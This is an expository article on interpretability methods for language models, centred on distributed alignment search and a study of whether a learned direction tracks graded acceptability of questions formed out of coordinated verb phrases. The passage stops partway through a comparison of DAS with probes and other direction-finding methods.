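# Testing whether an intervention subspace tracks a language model's mechanism: unseen items and graded behaviour

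## Intervention subspaces and graded sentence acceptability

An intervention subspace is a direction, or a small set of directions, in a neural network's internal activity that researchers overwrite to change the network's output. Researchers often use such subspaces as evidence of how a language model works. If overwriting one direction makes a model treat a singular subject as plural, the model may represent grammatical number along that direction. This inference can fail because a network has many directions, and a search that rewards any change in output may find one that plays little part when the network processes ordinary text.

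Researchers can test the inference further by trying the direction on items that weren't used to find it and, where the behaviour comes in degrees, by checking whether an item's position along the direction matches how strongly the model shows the behaviour. Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) do both in *Causal Drawbridges*, using an English construction that speakers accept to varying degrees. People generally accept "I know what she looked down and saw" and reject "I know what she baked cookies and won", and other sentences with the same structure fall in between. Their argument uses some linear algebra, a search method called distributed alignment search, and a little syntax.

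### Activations and projection

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Transformer models pass these vectors through a stack of layers, also called blocks. In each block, an attention module moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each token separately. Both modules read from a running vector, called the residual stream, and add their results back into it. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of interpretability methods on linguistic tasks, describes the residual stream as a bottleneck because anything in the input that affects the output has to be present in it at every layer, at one token or another.

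An activation is the vector that one component of the model produces at one token. Boguraev and Mahowald take activations from three places: the output of a whole block, the outputs of the attention heads before the model mixes them together, and the activations inside the MLP. The block output reflects everything computed so far, while the other two help show whether attention or the MLP is responsible for an effect.

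An activation with n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space. A direction is a vector a of length 1, and the dot product of an activation with a gives the activation's position along that direction. For example, in two dimensions, let a = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The activation b = (3, −1) has position 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, and the activation s = (2, 6) has position 1.2 + 4.8 = 6. The position contains no other information about the activation, so different activations can have the same position. The point (−1, 2) also has position 1, although its distance from b is 5.

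### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention copies part of a model's activation from one run into another. It starts from a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the feature under study. In one pair from *CausalGym*, "The author near the senators" takes "is" and "The authors near the senators" takes "are". The researcher runs the model on one input, the source, and stores its activation at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then runs the model on the other input, the base, replaces part of its activation at the same layer and token with the same part of the source's, and lets the run continue. If the model now predicts "are" after "The author near the senators", the copied part carried information that affects the choice of verb.

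Copying the entire activation would bring over every difference between the two inputs at that point. A one-dimensional interchange copies only the position along a. It replaces b with

b + (s·a − b·a)a

In the example above, s·a − b·a is 6 − 1 = 5, and 5a is (3, 4), so the new activation is (6, 3). Its position along a is 3.6 + 2.4 = 6, the same as the source's. The intervention doesn't change the position along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), which stays at the base's value of 3, although the source's is −2.

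The formula works only if a has length 1. Doubling its length, to (1.2, 1.6), also doubles both dot products, so the intervention moves b four times as far as it should, to (15, 15), which has position 21 on the original scale. For subspaces of several dimensions, *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026), a study of how language models represent figurative language, requires the vectors that span the subspace to each have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which examines how models guess a drug's properties from the form of its name, uses the one-dimensional version in an equivalent form, the base plus the projected difference between source and base.

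Researchers look for directions as well as single neurons because a network may spread one variable over several neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both. The network adds the two units, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive. For the input (0, 1), the hidden units are −0.34 and 0.94, the result is −1.2, and the answer is "false".

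With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the value of the first input from source to base should produce the answer "true". The source's hidden units are 0.60 and 1.28. Copying only the first hidden unit gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false". The network represents the first input along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which combines both hidden units, so an interchange along that direction succeeds. The base's position along it is 0 and the source's is 1, matching their first inputs. The interchange changes the base's hidden units to 0.60 and 1.28, which gives 0.08, or "true".

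### Distributed alignment search

In a network with two hidden units and known weights, we can work out by hand which direction encodes a variable, but a language model's activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows the direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns the direction by gradient descent, the kind of step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks.

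The search begins with a random vector a. For each training pair, it performs the interchange with the current a and computes the probability that the altered model assigns to the source's continuation, y_s. The loss for that pair is the cross-entropy, −log p*(y_s | b, s), where p* is the model under intervention and b and s are the two inputs. If y_s is "are", for example, the loss is 0.69 in natural logarithms when the altered model gives "are" a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 when the probability is 0.9. The search adds up the losses, calculates how a small change in each entry of a would alter the total, and adjusts a to reduce it. The model's weights stay fixed, so any effect DAS achieves comes from changing the network's internal state.

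Boguraev and Mahowald's training runs are short. Each makes one pass through 400 minimal pairs in batches of four, with an update after every fourth batch, for 25 updates in total. They repeat the training at every layer and at every token position from the point where the pair differs, with five random seeds for each. On gpt2, the smallest of the three models they examine internally, one run takes about five seconds.

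Fixed weights alone do not make the result trustworthy, because the search chooses *a* for its effect on the model's output. Boguraev and Mahowald therefore also train every intervention a second time with control labels and subtract the control's score.

Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found that DAS located causal variables better than the other methods they compared in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a later open competition built on that benchmark, records substantial improvements from entries that used non-linear transformations. A single linear direction is a deliberately simple tool, but it is useful for studying graded behaviour because it gives every sentence one number, which researchers can compare directly with the strength of the behaviour.

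### Two scores for an intervention

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions after which the model gives the counterfactual output predicted by a hypothesis about it. If the model gives the predicted output after 170 of 200 interventions, the IIA is 0.85. Geiger and colleagues report IIA for a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (equal or unequal), a task with two possible answers. DAS found subspaces with an IIA of up to 1.00, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search over groups of neurons.

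Papers define the score slightly differently. *The Geometry of Metaphor* counts how often the intervention flips the prediction in the expected direction. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) counts matches with the label that a hypothesised algorithm would give after the same swap, as Geiger and colleagues do. The second definition can include pairs whose correct result is no change. A subspace that flips every answer would score badly on those pairs, but a count of flips alone would not reveal the fault.

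Since IIA records only whether the answer is right, it loses information about size. The odds score (ODDS) keeps it. Arora and colleagues define it as a log odds-ratio:

ODDS = log [ p(y_b | b) / p(y_s | b) × p*(y_s | b, s) / p*(y_b | b, s) ]

Here y_b is the continuation that suits the base, y_s is the one that suits the source, p is the original model and p* is the model under intervention. Suppose that, given the base, the original model assigns probability 0.8 to y_b and 0.1 to y_s, and the intervention changes these to 0.3 and 0.5. The ratios 0.8/0.1 = 8 and 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 multiply to 13.3, and the score is the natural logarithm of that product, 2.59. A score of 0 means that the intervention left the odds between the two continuations unchanged, and a negative score means that it shifted them toward y_b instead of y_s.

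If the intervention had produced 0.45 and 0.40 instead, the base's continuation would still be more probable. An accuracy score that compares the two would count this as a failure, while ODDS would be log(8 × 0.889) = 1.96, most of the way to the earlier 2.59. But ODDS depends only on ratios, so if the intervention drove the two probabilities down to 0.03 and 0.05, the score would again be 2.59, even though 92 per cent of the model's probability would now be on other continuations. A high ODDS therefore shows that the intervention shifted the balance between two words, but not whether the model still behaves normally in other respects.

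### Questions out of coordinated phrases

In "I know what she smiled at", "what" is the object of "at" but comes at the front of the clause, leaving the place after "at" empty. Linguists call "what" the filler, the empty place the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. Forming such a dependency is called extraction. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) studies seven constructions with these dependencies, including questions, relative clauses and clefts such as "It was the gazelle that the lion ate".

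In a filler-gap dependency, the filler and the gap each require the other. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy illustrate this in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (2022) with "devour", a verb that needs an object. "I know what the lion devoured yesterday" becomes ungrammatical if "that" replaces "what", because the gap then has no filler. "I know that the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday" becomes ungrammatical if "what" replaces "that", because the filler then has no gap. Several clauses can separate a filler from its gap.

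Some phrases still resist extraction, and linguists call them islands. In 1967 John Robert Ross proposed the Coordinate Structure Constraint for phrases joined by words like "and". It says that a speaker may not move one of the joined phrases away or move anything out of one. Chaves (2024) gives the full wording, which makes an exception when each joined phrase contains a gap for the same filler, as in "What did she buy and eat?" The constraint correctly rules out "What does she like to drink gin and eat?" Ross already knew that it also rules out some sentences English speakers find natural, such as "What did Alex run to the store and buy?"

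Fergus, Belluck and colleagues (2025), in *Islands Result from Clash of Functions*, attribute the difference to the function of "and". In its logical use, "and" presents two events as equals, which clashes with a question about something in only one of them. The clash disappears when the two verbs describe a single complex event in which one part leads to the other. "Looked down and saw" describes such an event, because she sees something by looking down. "Baked cookies and won" presents two separate events, even if a reader can connect them by imagining a baking contest.

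They tested the idea by asking people whether each plain sentence, such as "She woke up and thought of a great solution", described one event or two. The more people answered "two", the lower other participants rated the corresponding question, while ratings of the plain sentence did not fall. An indirect measure, based on whether people preferred "and" or "or" when the sentence was negated, gave similar results and correlated with the direct one at 0.77. The rating of the question also rose by about 0.44 of a point on a seven-point scale when a preceding sentence put the questioned phrase in capital letters.

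Whether the first verb takes an object also affects ratings. "Looked" in "looked down" takes no object, so a reader cannot mistake "what" for its object. "Baked" does take one, so the reader may at first take "what" as its object, before reaching "cookies". In a follow-up with 96 items, Fergus and Goldberg, in *Combined Constructions Must be Compatible*, found that a first verb phrase without an object improved ratings of questions by about 1.3 points more than ratings of plain sentences. The measures of event structure still predicted ratings when the researchers controlled for this effect and for word frequency. At least two properties therefore vary together across these sentences, which makes it harder to tell what a direction that separates good items from bad ones represents.

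### The human ratings

Boguraev and Mahowald take their human data from Fergus and colleagues, who wrote 46 sentences with coordinated verb phrases and turned each into a question about the object of the second verb. Participants rated the questions from 1, "completely unnatural", to 7, "perfectly natural". The study recruited 442 people across its tasks, so roughly twenty people judged each item in each task.

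Boguraev and Mahowald use "conjunct" for the whole coordinated verb phrase in such an item, whereas most linguists would use it for each half. "Looked down and saw" has a mean rating of 6.29, "drove to the market and bought" 5.24, "cooked dinner and read" 2.76, and "baked cookies and won" 2.16. Each mean is only a rough estimate because it comes from twenty judgments. If individual ratings of an item had a standard deviation of 1.5, say, the standard error of its mean would be about a third of a point. The gap between 6.29 and 2.16 is far larger than that, but the gap between 6.29 and the 6.16 of "woke up and smelled" is smaller, so a model that ranked those two the other way round would not clearly be wrong.

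The plain sentences do not explain the spread in question ratings. In the 96-item follow-up, mean ratings of the questions ranged from 1.67 to 6.33, while the corresponding plain sentences averaged 6.45. People find nearly all the coordinated phrases natural in plain sentences, and the low ratings appear only in questions formed from them.

The raters judged direct questions, such as "What did she bake cookies and win?" Boguraev and Mahowald changed these into past-tense embedded questions to make minimal pairs. For example, "I know what she baked cookies and won" is paired with "I know that she baked cookies and won", which needs an object after "won". They varied the opening words and the subject to generate hundreds of pairs for each conjunct. They dropped items that used a question word other than "what" or that continued after the gap, which left 33 of the 46. They assume that the original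 ratings also apply to the embedded questions, which nobody rated.

### Surprisal and the wh-licensing score

Because a language model gives no ratings, researchers can use its word probabilities to measure how strongly it predicts a gap. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context, so less probable words have higher surprisal. With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3.

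The wh-licensing score combines four surprisals. Two continuations, one that implies a gap and one that fills it, each follow a sentence with "what" and the same sentence with "that". After "looked down and saw", a full stop implies a gap, and "it" or "the" begins an object. Writing S for surprisal, the score is

(S(no gap | what) − S(no gap | that)) − (S(gap | what) − S(gap | that))

If the model has linked "what" to a coming gap, an object should be more surprising after "what" than after "that", which makes the first bracket positive. A full stop should be less surprising after "what", which makes the second bracket negative. The score subtracts the second bracket from the first, so a strong expectation of a gap gives a high score. The following table uses invented surprisals to show the calculation.

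| Conjunct | Continuation | After "what" | After "that" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | object (no gap) | 8.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| looked down and saw | full stop (gap) | 2.5 | 5.5 | −3.0 |
| baked cookies and won | object (no gap) | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| baked cookies and won | full stop (gap) | 6.1 | 6.3 | −0.2 |

The extractable conjunct scores 3.5 − (−3.0) = 6.5, and the unextractable one scores 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8. The comparison with "that" matters because some verbs appear without an object more readily than others. "She won" is a complete sentence, while "she saw" is less obviously one. A full stop might be likely after "won" for that reason alone, and subtracting its surprisal in the "that" sentence removes this advantage.

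The actual scores are similar in size. Boguraev and Mahowald report 6.75 and 0.83 for the two conjuncts in gpt2, 5.68 and 0.86 in pythia-410m-deduped, and 4.90 and 0.08 in Qwen2-0.5b. Other conjuncts lie closer to the boundary. In gpt2, "ran out and got" scores 2.99 and "read a magazine and enrolled in" scores 1.97, although people rate the first 5.89 and the second 2.11.

When written in terms of probabilities, the wh-licensing score is a log odds-ratio, like ODDS. It compares the odds of a gap after "what" with the odds of a gap after "that". If the base is the "that" sentence, the source is the "what" sentence, and an intervention makes the model respond to the base exactly as it responds to the source, then the intervention's ODDS equals the wh-licensing score, apart from the base of the logarithm. A conjunct with a low score therefore leaves little room for a high ODDS on such a pair,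 because the model's predictions for the source and base are already nearly the same.

Boguraev and Mahowald use a different kind of pair to find a direction that controls extraction itself. Both sentences contain "what", and only the conjunct changes. The base might be "I saw what she baked cookies and won", with "the" as its continuation, and the source "I saw what she looked down and saw", with a full stop. DAS normally trains with each sentence in a pair as the base in turn, but here the unextractable sentence is always the base because it has no grammatical continuation to use as a target. They use eight highly acceptable and eight highly unacceptable conjuncts, and hold out some of each for testing.

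Once the search has produced a vector a, Boguraev and Mahowald project activations onto it for 100 sentences of every conjunct, including conjuncts outside the training set. Averaging these projections gives each conjunct a position that they can compare with its wh-licensing score. The training objective contains no information about degrees of acceptability, because its target is a full stop for every pair, whether people rated the source conjunct 5.00 (as with "sat back and enjoyed") or 6.29.

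## What a subspace must do to count as the model's mechanism

When researchers say that a subspace encodes a behaviour, they may mean one of three things. The subspace is *readable* if its activations carry information about the behaviour. It is *effective* if overwriting it changes the behaviour. It is *used* if the model relies on it to produce the behaviour on ordinary inputs, without any overwriting. A subspace is faithful if it carries the variable the model uses, so showing that it is readable or effective doesn't show that it is faithful.

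### Readable, effective and used

Researchers usually test whether a property is readable from activations by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, probed a vision transformer trained to count black shapes in an image. A vision transformer works much like a language model, except that most of its vectors belong to patches of the image, and one extra vector, called the CLS token, collects information for the final answer. In the last layers, a probe could recover the total count from the vector at a single shape with over 90 per cent accuracy. But when Huang and Chang replaced that vector with one from an image with a different count, the model's answer stayed the same. They suggest that attention has stopped moving information from the shapes to the CLS token by this stage, so the count is still present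 but nothing later depends on it.

A probe can recover information from a language model that the model's output does not reflect. In an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74 per cent of the trials where the model had answered wrongly, 37 times the rate expected by chance. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that correlates with the property it is meant to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into features and ranked them twice, by their weight in a probe and by their influence on the output. Removing the features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output substantially more often than removing the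 same number that ranked high only for the probe.

A vector may also affect the model's answer even when probes can decode little from it. In the middle layers of the counting model, probes recovered little about the total number of shapes from the vector at a shape, but copying that vector from an image with two shapes to an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, give an example of an effect that doesn't reflect the model's ordinary processing. They gave a Llama model examples of English words with Spanish translations, then shuffled the translations so that "dog" went with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". Adding a "function vector", an average of attention outputs from correctly matched prompts, made the model translate properly again. If the vector worked by recreating the model's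 normal state, it should also have worked when scaled to the length of the normal difference between the two kinds of prompt. That difference had a median length of 0.78, while the vector's length was 20.22, 26 times as long. The vector produced 82 per cent of the effect of copying the correct activations at every layer from that point on, but less than 2 per cent when scaled to the normal length.

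Copying the model's own activation from the correct prompt at that one layer had no measurable effect either. The model may hold the relevant state at layers or tokens this test didn't cover, but the function vector evidently doesn't work by restoring the normal activation where the researchers added it. Searching for an effective subspace carries a related risk of finding a dormant direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes such directions as "hidden pathways" that are inactive on natural inputs.

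Shih and colleagues also found a subspace that a model does use. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write the state after each one. Part of the state is a bit, 0 or 1, that depends on the order of the moves. From any given state, a move either flips the bit or leaves it alone. The researchers changed the model's internal value of the bit without changing the text it had written. If the edit turns a 0 into a 1, the model should next write 0 after a move that flips the bit and 1 after a move that leaves it alone. An edit that only pushed the model toward writing 1 would fail when the move flips the bit. The model wrote the bit implied by the edited value in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent for edits to random subspaces of the same dimension.

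Researchers can also test whether a model uses information by removing it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a system uses information about a property if its performance gets worse when someone removes that information and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Leaving the rest unchanged is hard. Suppose a model correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" after "The man with the children", and the preference disappears when a researcher removes information about whether the nouns are singular or plural. If the edit also damaged information about which noun is the subject, the result doesn't show that the model was using the nouns' number.

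### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction gives a more exact meaning to the claim that a model uses a subspace. A researcher states a hypothesis as a small causal model with named variables, then aligns each variable with part of the network. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on finding such alignments, explains that under this theory a network realises a variable only if interventions on the variable have matching interventions inside the network.

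*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with the task of judging whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. Its causal model is a circuit with three computed variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair match and 0 if they differ, B₂ does the same for the second pair, and C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The paper also describes a small neural network that implements this circuit. Two of its hidden units compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ from the first pair of inputs, with any negative result set to 0. Both units are 0 when the inputs match and one is positive when they differ, so B₁ corresponds to whether the two units are equal.

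If the first pair differ and the second pair match, then B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1 and C = 0. Setting B₁ to 1 changes C to 1, so copying the two hidden units from a run in which the first pair match should change the network's answer from "no" to "yes". If both pairs differ, C starts at 1, and the same copy should change the answer from "yes" to "no". The alignment is correct only if the network's answer matches the circuit's in both situations.

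Geiger, Harding and Icard write the general condition as an equation. Let L be the network, H the causal model and i an intervention on L. The function ω translates i into an intervention on H, and τ translates the resulting state of the network into values of H's variables. The condition is

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the causal model. The equation has to hold for every intervention the alignment covers.

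For coordinated phrases, the causal model might contain a variable for how easily a conjunct allows extraction. Giving "baked cookies and won" the value for "looked down and saw" should raise the probability the language model gives to a gap after "what". The same change should have much less effect after "that", because the sentence then has no filler. A direction that made full stops more likely in any sentence would pass the test with "what" but fail the one with "that". Boguraev and Mahowald train the direction for this variable only on pairs in which both sentences contain "what", so the training doesn't distinguish a direction that tracks extraction from one that makes full stops more likely everywhere.

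The condition also depends on which alignments researchers allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network if the alignment can be any function. In its experiments, networks with random weights reached nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy. A search for one linear direction has much less freedom, so its success is more informative, but it still assumes that the network represents the variable linearly.

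### Why a narrow set of inputs may not be enough

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept causal abstraction as an account of what it means for a system to carry out a computation, but they doubt that it always gives a good explanation. They argue that it would be hard to ask for more than causal abstraction if we wanted to explain only a fixed list of inputs and outputs. But researchers see a small sample of what a system does and usually want to know what it would do in other cases, or after further training. Most tasks are also open-ended, so nobody can list every instance in advance.

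Their example is a child who can judge whether two pairs have the same relation when one pair is shapes and the other is faces. We might explain this by saying that the child compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. If so, a child who can tell up from down should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A child who fails with arrows at most represented sameness for a limited range of objects, a limit the original test would not have revealed.

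Distributed alignment search has the same problem because it learns from examples. A direction might carry the right variable only on the inputs used to find it, and this risk grows as search methods become more powerful. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore find it sensible, at least when the aim is to predict new cases, to say that a structure represents something only if it is central to how the system generalises.

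One could instead limit the claim to the inputs that were tested. Harding's criteria do something like this by defining representation relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that building the task into the definition makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. Boguraev and Mahowald could claim only that the model uses their direction to tell highly acceptable conjuncts from highly unacceptable ones, but they also want to explain the degrees of acceptability in between.

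### The argument from graded behaviour

Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A faithful mechanism must explain the full range of the model's behaviour.
2. If the subspace is that mechanism, conjuncts with intermediate behaviour should lie between the extremes.
3. They do.
4. So the subspace is probably faithful.

The subspace must account for the full range of cases, because it could otherwise be responding only to a narrow set of inputs. A model could have memorised phrases like "looked down and saw", and a direction that detected them would explain the extremes but not the cases in between. The subspace should also account for the model's mistakes. gpt2 scores "ran out and got" lower than people's ratings would suggest, so a faithful direction should place it lower too.

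However, a subspace can be part of a mechanism without explaining everything. In one version of the task with moves and states, Shih and colleagues found that disabling any single component of the route from the stored bit to the next answer removed at most 24 per cent of the edit's effect. Disabling a route of four attention connections removed 69 per cent. Boguraev and Mahowald likewise don't claim to have worked out the full blocking mechanism. "Explain" in the first premise therefore has to allow for contributions from outside the subspace.

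They report high correlations between a conjunct's average position along the direction and its wh-licensing score, at tokens throughout the conjunct, as evidence that intermediate conjuncts lie between the extremes. They use the absolute value of the correlation because the search may put the extractable conjuncts at either end of the direction. A high correlation is slightly weaker evidence than the premise requires, since two well-separated groups can produce one even if the items between them are out of order.

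Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion could be false, because intermediate conjuncts might lie in the middle for some reason other than faithfulness. The argument is inductive, so its strength depends on how likely the same observation would be if a rival explanation were true.

Suppose a researcher initially gives a probability of 50 per cent to the direction being faithful, 30 per cent to its tracking some property of the words that accompanies extractability but that the model doesn't use to predict gaps, and 20 per cent to its separating the training items by accident. Suppose also that the conjuncts would line up with probability 0.9 if the direction is faithful, 0.7 if it tracks the accompanying property, and 0.1 if it separates the items by accident. If they do line up, she multiplies each initial probability by the corresponding figure, which gives 0.45, 0.21 and 0.02,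 and divides each result by the total, 0.68. The new probabilities are 66, 31 and 3 per cent, so the observation has made an accident much less likely but hasn't reduced the probability that the direction tracks the accompanying property.

Boguraev and Mahowald provide some evidence that such a property exists. They trained a simple classifier on GloVe embeddings, which are vectors that represent words based on which other words appear near them in a large body of text. They tested it on each of the sixteen training conjuncts after training it on the other fifteen. It correctly classified 75 per cent of them as extractable or unextractable from the first verb alone, and all of them from the whole first verb phrase. They acknowledge that they can't rule out surface properties such as transitivity (whether a verb takes an object).

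The classifier sorted only conjuncts from the two extremes, so its success doesn't show that the same properties would rank the intermediate ones correctly. A direction for transitivity could also still be faithful, if the model itself uses the first verb's transitivity to predict whether there will be a gap.

### Graded behaviour from a yes/no mechanism

The premise that intermediate conjuncts should lie between the extremes can also fail. A model might use a yes/no gate to determine whether extraction is possible, then add graded information later, such as how familiar the phrase is. In the following invented example, an open gate adds 4 to the wh-licensing score.

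| Conjunct | Position (gate) | From the gate | Added later | Wh-licensing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 1 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| C | 0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| D | 0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gate is a faithful mechanism for blocking extraction, but B and C don't lie between A and D along it. Rejecting every subspace without intermediate positions would therefore wrongly exclude this one. Position and score still correlate at 0.89, so a high correlation doesn't show that the mechanism itself is graded.

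Linguists have a similar disagreement about people. On the traditional view, grammar either allows a sentence or forbids it, and other factors account for degrees of acceptability. For example, "The rat the cat the dog chased ate died" is arguably grammatical but overloads memory. Villata and Tabor (2021) argue in *A self-organized sentence processing theory of gradience* that much of the variation comes from the grammar itself. They point out that a yes/no grammar with random noise should make ratings cluster around two values, and that attempts to find this pattern have had mixed results.

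In their model, people build a structure even when its parts fit together badly. Each link between parts has a value for how well it fits, and the sentence's grammaticality is the product of these values. Two links with values of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.54, and adding a perfect link with a value of 1 doesn't change the result. Intermediate acceptability is therefore a property of the structure and doesn't require a separate process.

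*MG Parsing as a Model of Gradient Acceptability in Syntactic Islands* (De Santo, 2020) shows how a yes/no grammar could produce graded judgments. The model is a parser that predicts a sentence's structure and keeps each predicted piece in memory until that piece can be processed. A sentence should be less acceptable the longer its longest-held piece stays in memory. If two sentences tie, the one whose moved phrases travelled a shorter distance through the structure should be more acceptable.

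| Sentence | Longest wait | Total distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Who thinks the speech interrupted the primetime TV show? | 5 | 9 |
| Who thinks the speech about global warming interrupted the primetime TV show? | 11 | 9 |
| What do you think interrupted the primetime TV show? | 11 | 14 |
| What do you think the speech about interrupted the primetime TV show? | 17 | 20 |

People's ratings follow the same order, from best to worst. Only the last sentence breaks a grammatical rule, so the rule alone can't explain the differences among the other three. Across three types of island, none of them coordinated phrases, the parser's predictions matched people's ratings in all but one pairwise comparison. In the exception, an ungrammatical sentence was easier for the parser to process than a grammatical one, but people rated the ungrammatical sentence lower. De Santo notes that a separate grammatical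 constraint would explain this, and doesn't claim to have settled where gradience comes from.

A language model could work either way. If it resembled De Santo's parser, a direction for the grammatical decision would divide conjuncts into two groups, and other parts of the network would make their scores graded. If it resembled Villata and Tabor's model, the direction itself could take intermediate values. Boguraev and Mahowald favour a graded account, hypothesising that "and" can be closer to or further from a purely logical meaning. They contrast this with Ross's proposal that "went to the store and bought" derives from "went to the store to buy" and so isn't true coordination.

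The average positions don't distinguish these accounts, because each is an average over 100 sentences. If a gate were open in 60 of the 100 sentences, the conjunct's average position would be 0.6 even though every sentence was at 0 or 1. Plotting the sentences separately would show the difference, because a graded variable would put most sentences near 0.6 and a gate would put none there.

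## Causal effect, and how much of it the search method supplies

Because distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses a direction by its effect on the output, a high ODDS or IIA score partly reflects how good the search is. If the search can also produce a large effect in a model that has no relevant mechanism, a large effect in a trained model is only weak evidence that the mechanism exists there. Researchers therefore run the same search on problems where there is no mechanism to find and compare the scores.

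### How a search can create an effect

Sutter, Yao and colleagues, including Boguraev and Mahowald, explain in *Parasite Features* (2026) how this can happen with a single direction. In their example, an English model makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and they add one neuron that holds −1 when the subject is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before on every input.

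Suppose that another dimension in the same layer controls the verb, with 0 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" then has the activation (−1, 0) and "The woman next to the counter" has (1, 0). Both should take "is". Let a = (0.71, 0.71), which lies halfway between the two dimensions. The man's position along a is −0.71 and the woman's is 0.71, so an interchange from the woman to the man adds 1.41a, or (1, 1). The new activation is (0, 1), and the model predicts "are". The model never computes the verb's number from the subject's gender, but the intervention makes it look as though it does.

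Sutter and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" for the combination of a discriminative direction, which separates two kinds of input, and a steering direction, which changes the output.

A simplified calculation shows how much this can add to a score. Let v be the source's activation minus the base's, let g be a steering direction of length 1, and suppose that each unit of movement along g raises the log odds of the source's continuation by 1. An interchange along a moves the activation along g by (v·a)(a·g). The largest value this can take is

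(|v| + v·g) / 2

where |v| is the length of v, and the search reaches it by placing a halfway between the directions of v and g. Copying the source's whole activation would move the base along g by only v·g.

If v = (12, 5) and g = (0, 1), then |v| is 13. Copying the whole activation raises the log odds by 5, but copying only the component along the best single direction raises them by 9. The extra 4 comes from the first dimension, which has no effect on the output by itself. Real networks are not linear like this. DAS also has to find one direction for many pairs, so v is best read as the average difference between the two classes. The calculation still shows why a large difference of any kind between the classes helps the search.

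### Effects in untrained models

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a variant that learns how many dimensions to copy as well as which ones. They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to answer "yes" if the amount fell within the range and "no" otherwise. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time.

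Wu and colleagues tested four hypotheses about how Alpaca decides whether an amount falls within a range. The two in which Alpaca checks the amount against the lower limit, or against both limits, reached an IIA of at least 0.85. The other two, in which it computes the middle of the range or stores the range as one variable, peaked at about 0.72. They concluded that Alpaca checks the limits.

The baseline replaced the learned rotation with a random one and gave an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.50 for the two successful hypotheses and 0.60 for the rejected ones. It shows what an intervention achieves without training, but not what training can achieve when there is no mechanism. The search raised IIA from 0.60 to 0.72 even for the rejected hypotheses. Some of that gain may come from the search itself, and some may reflect partial overlap between those hypotheses and Alpaca's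 real method.

A randomly initialised model is a better test because it has had no chance to learn a mechanism. Arora and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues' search method had a substantial effect in such a model, and also when the required continuations were irrelevant to the task. In their own experiments, they applied DAS to two grammatical tasks, one of them a filler-gap dependency, using pythia-1b checkpoints from different stages of training. DAS had an effect at every stage, including before training began.

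The simplified calculation suggests why. Random weights still turn different words into different activations, so v is not zero, and moving an activation in almost any direction changes the output probabilities a little. Even if the two inputs don't differ along the steering direction, so that v·g is 0, the search can still achieve an effect of half the length of v.

### DAS compared with other methods

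Some of the effect in trained models may have the same origin as the effect in untrained models. To examine how much, Arora and colleagues compared DAS with methods that don't use the model's output, on 29 grammatical tasks and nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each task, they trained on 400 pairs and tested on 100 others.

Every method supplied one direction for the same one-dimensional interchange. A linear probe learns to classify the activations, and its weights serve as the direction. Difference in means subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other. The comparison also included linear discriminant analysis, two unsupervised methods and a random direction. The overall score was the highest ODDS at any token region in each layer, averaged across layers and tasks.

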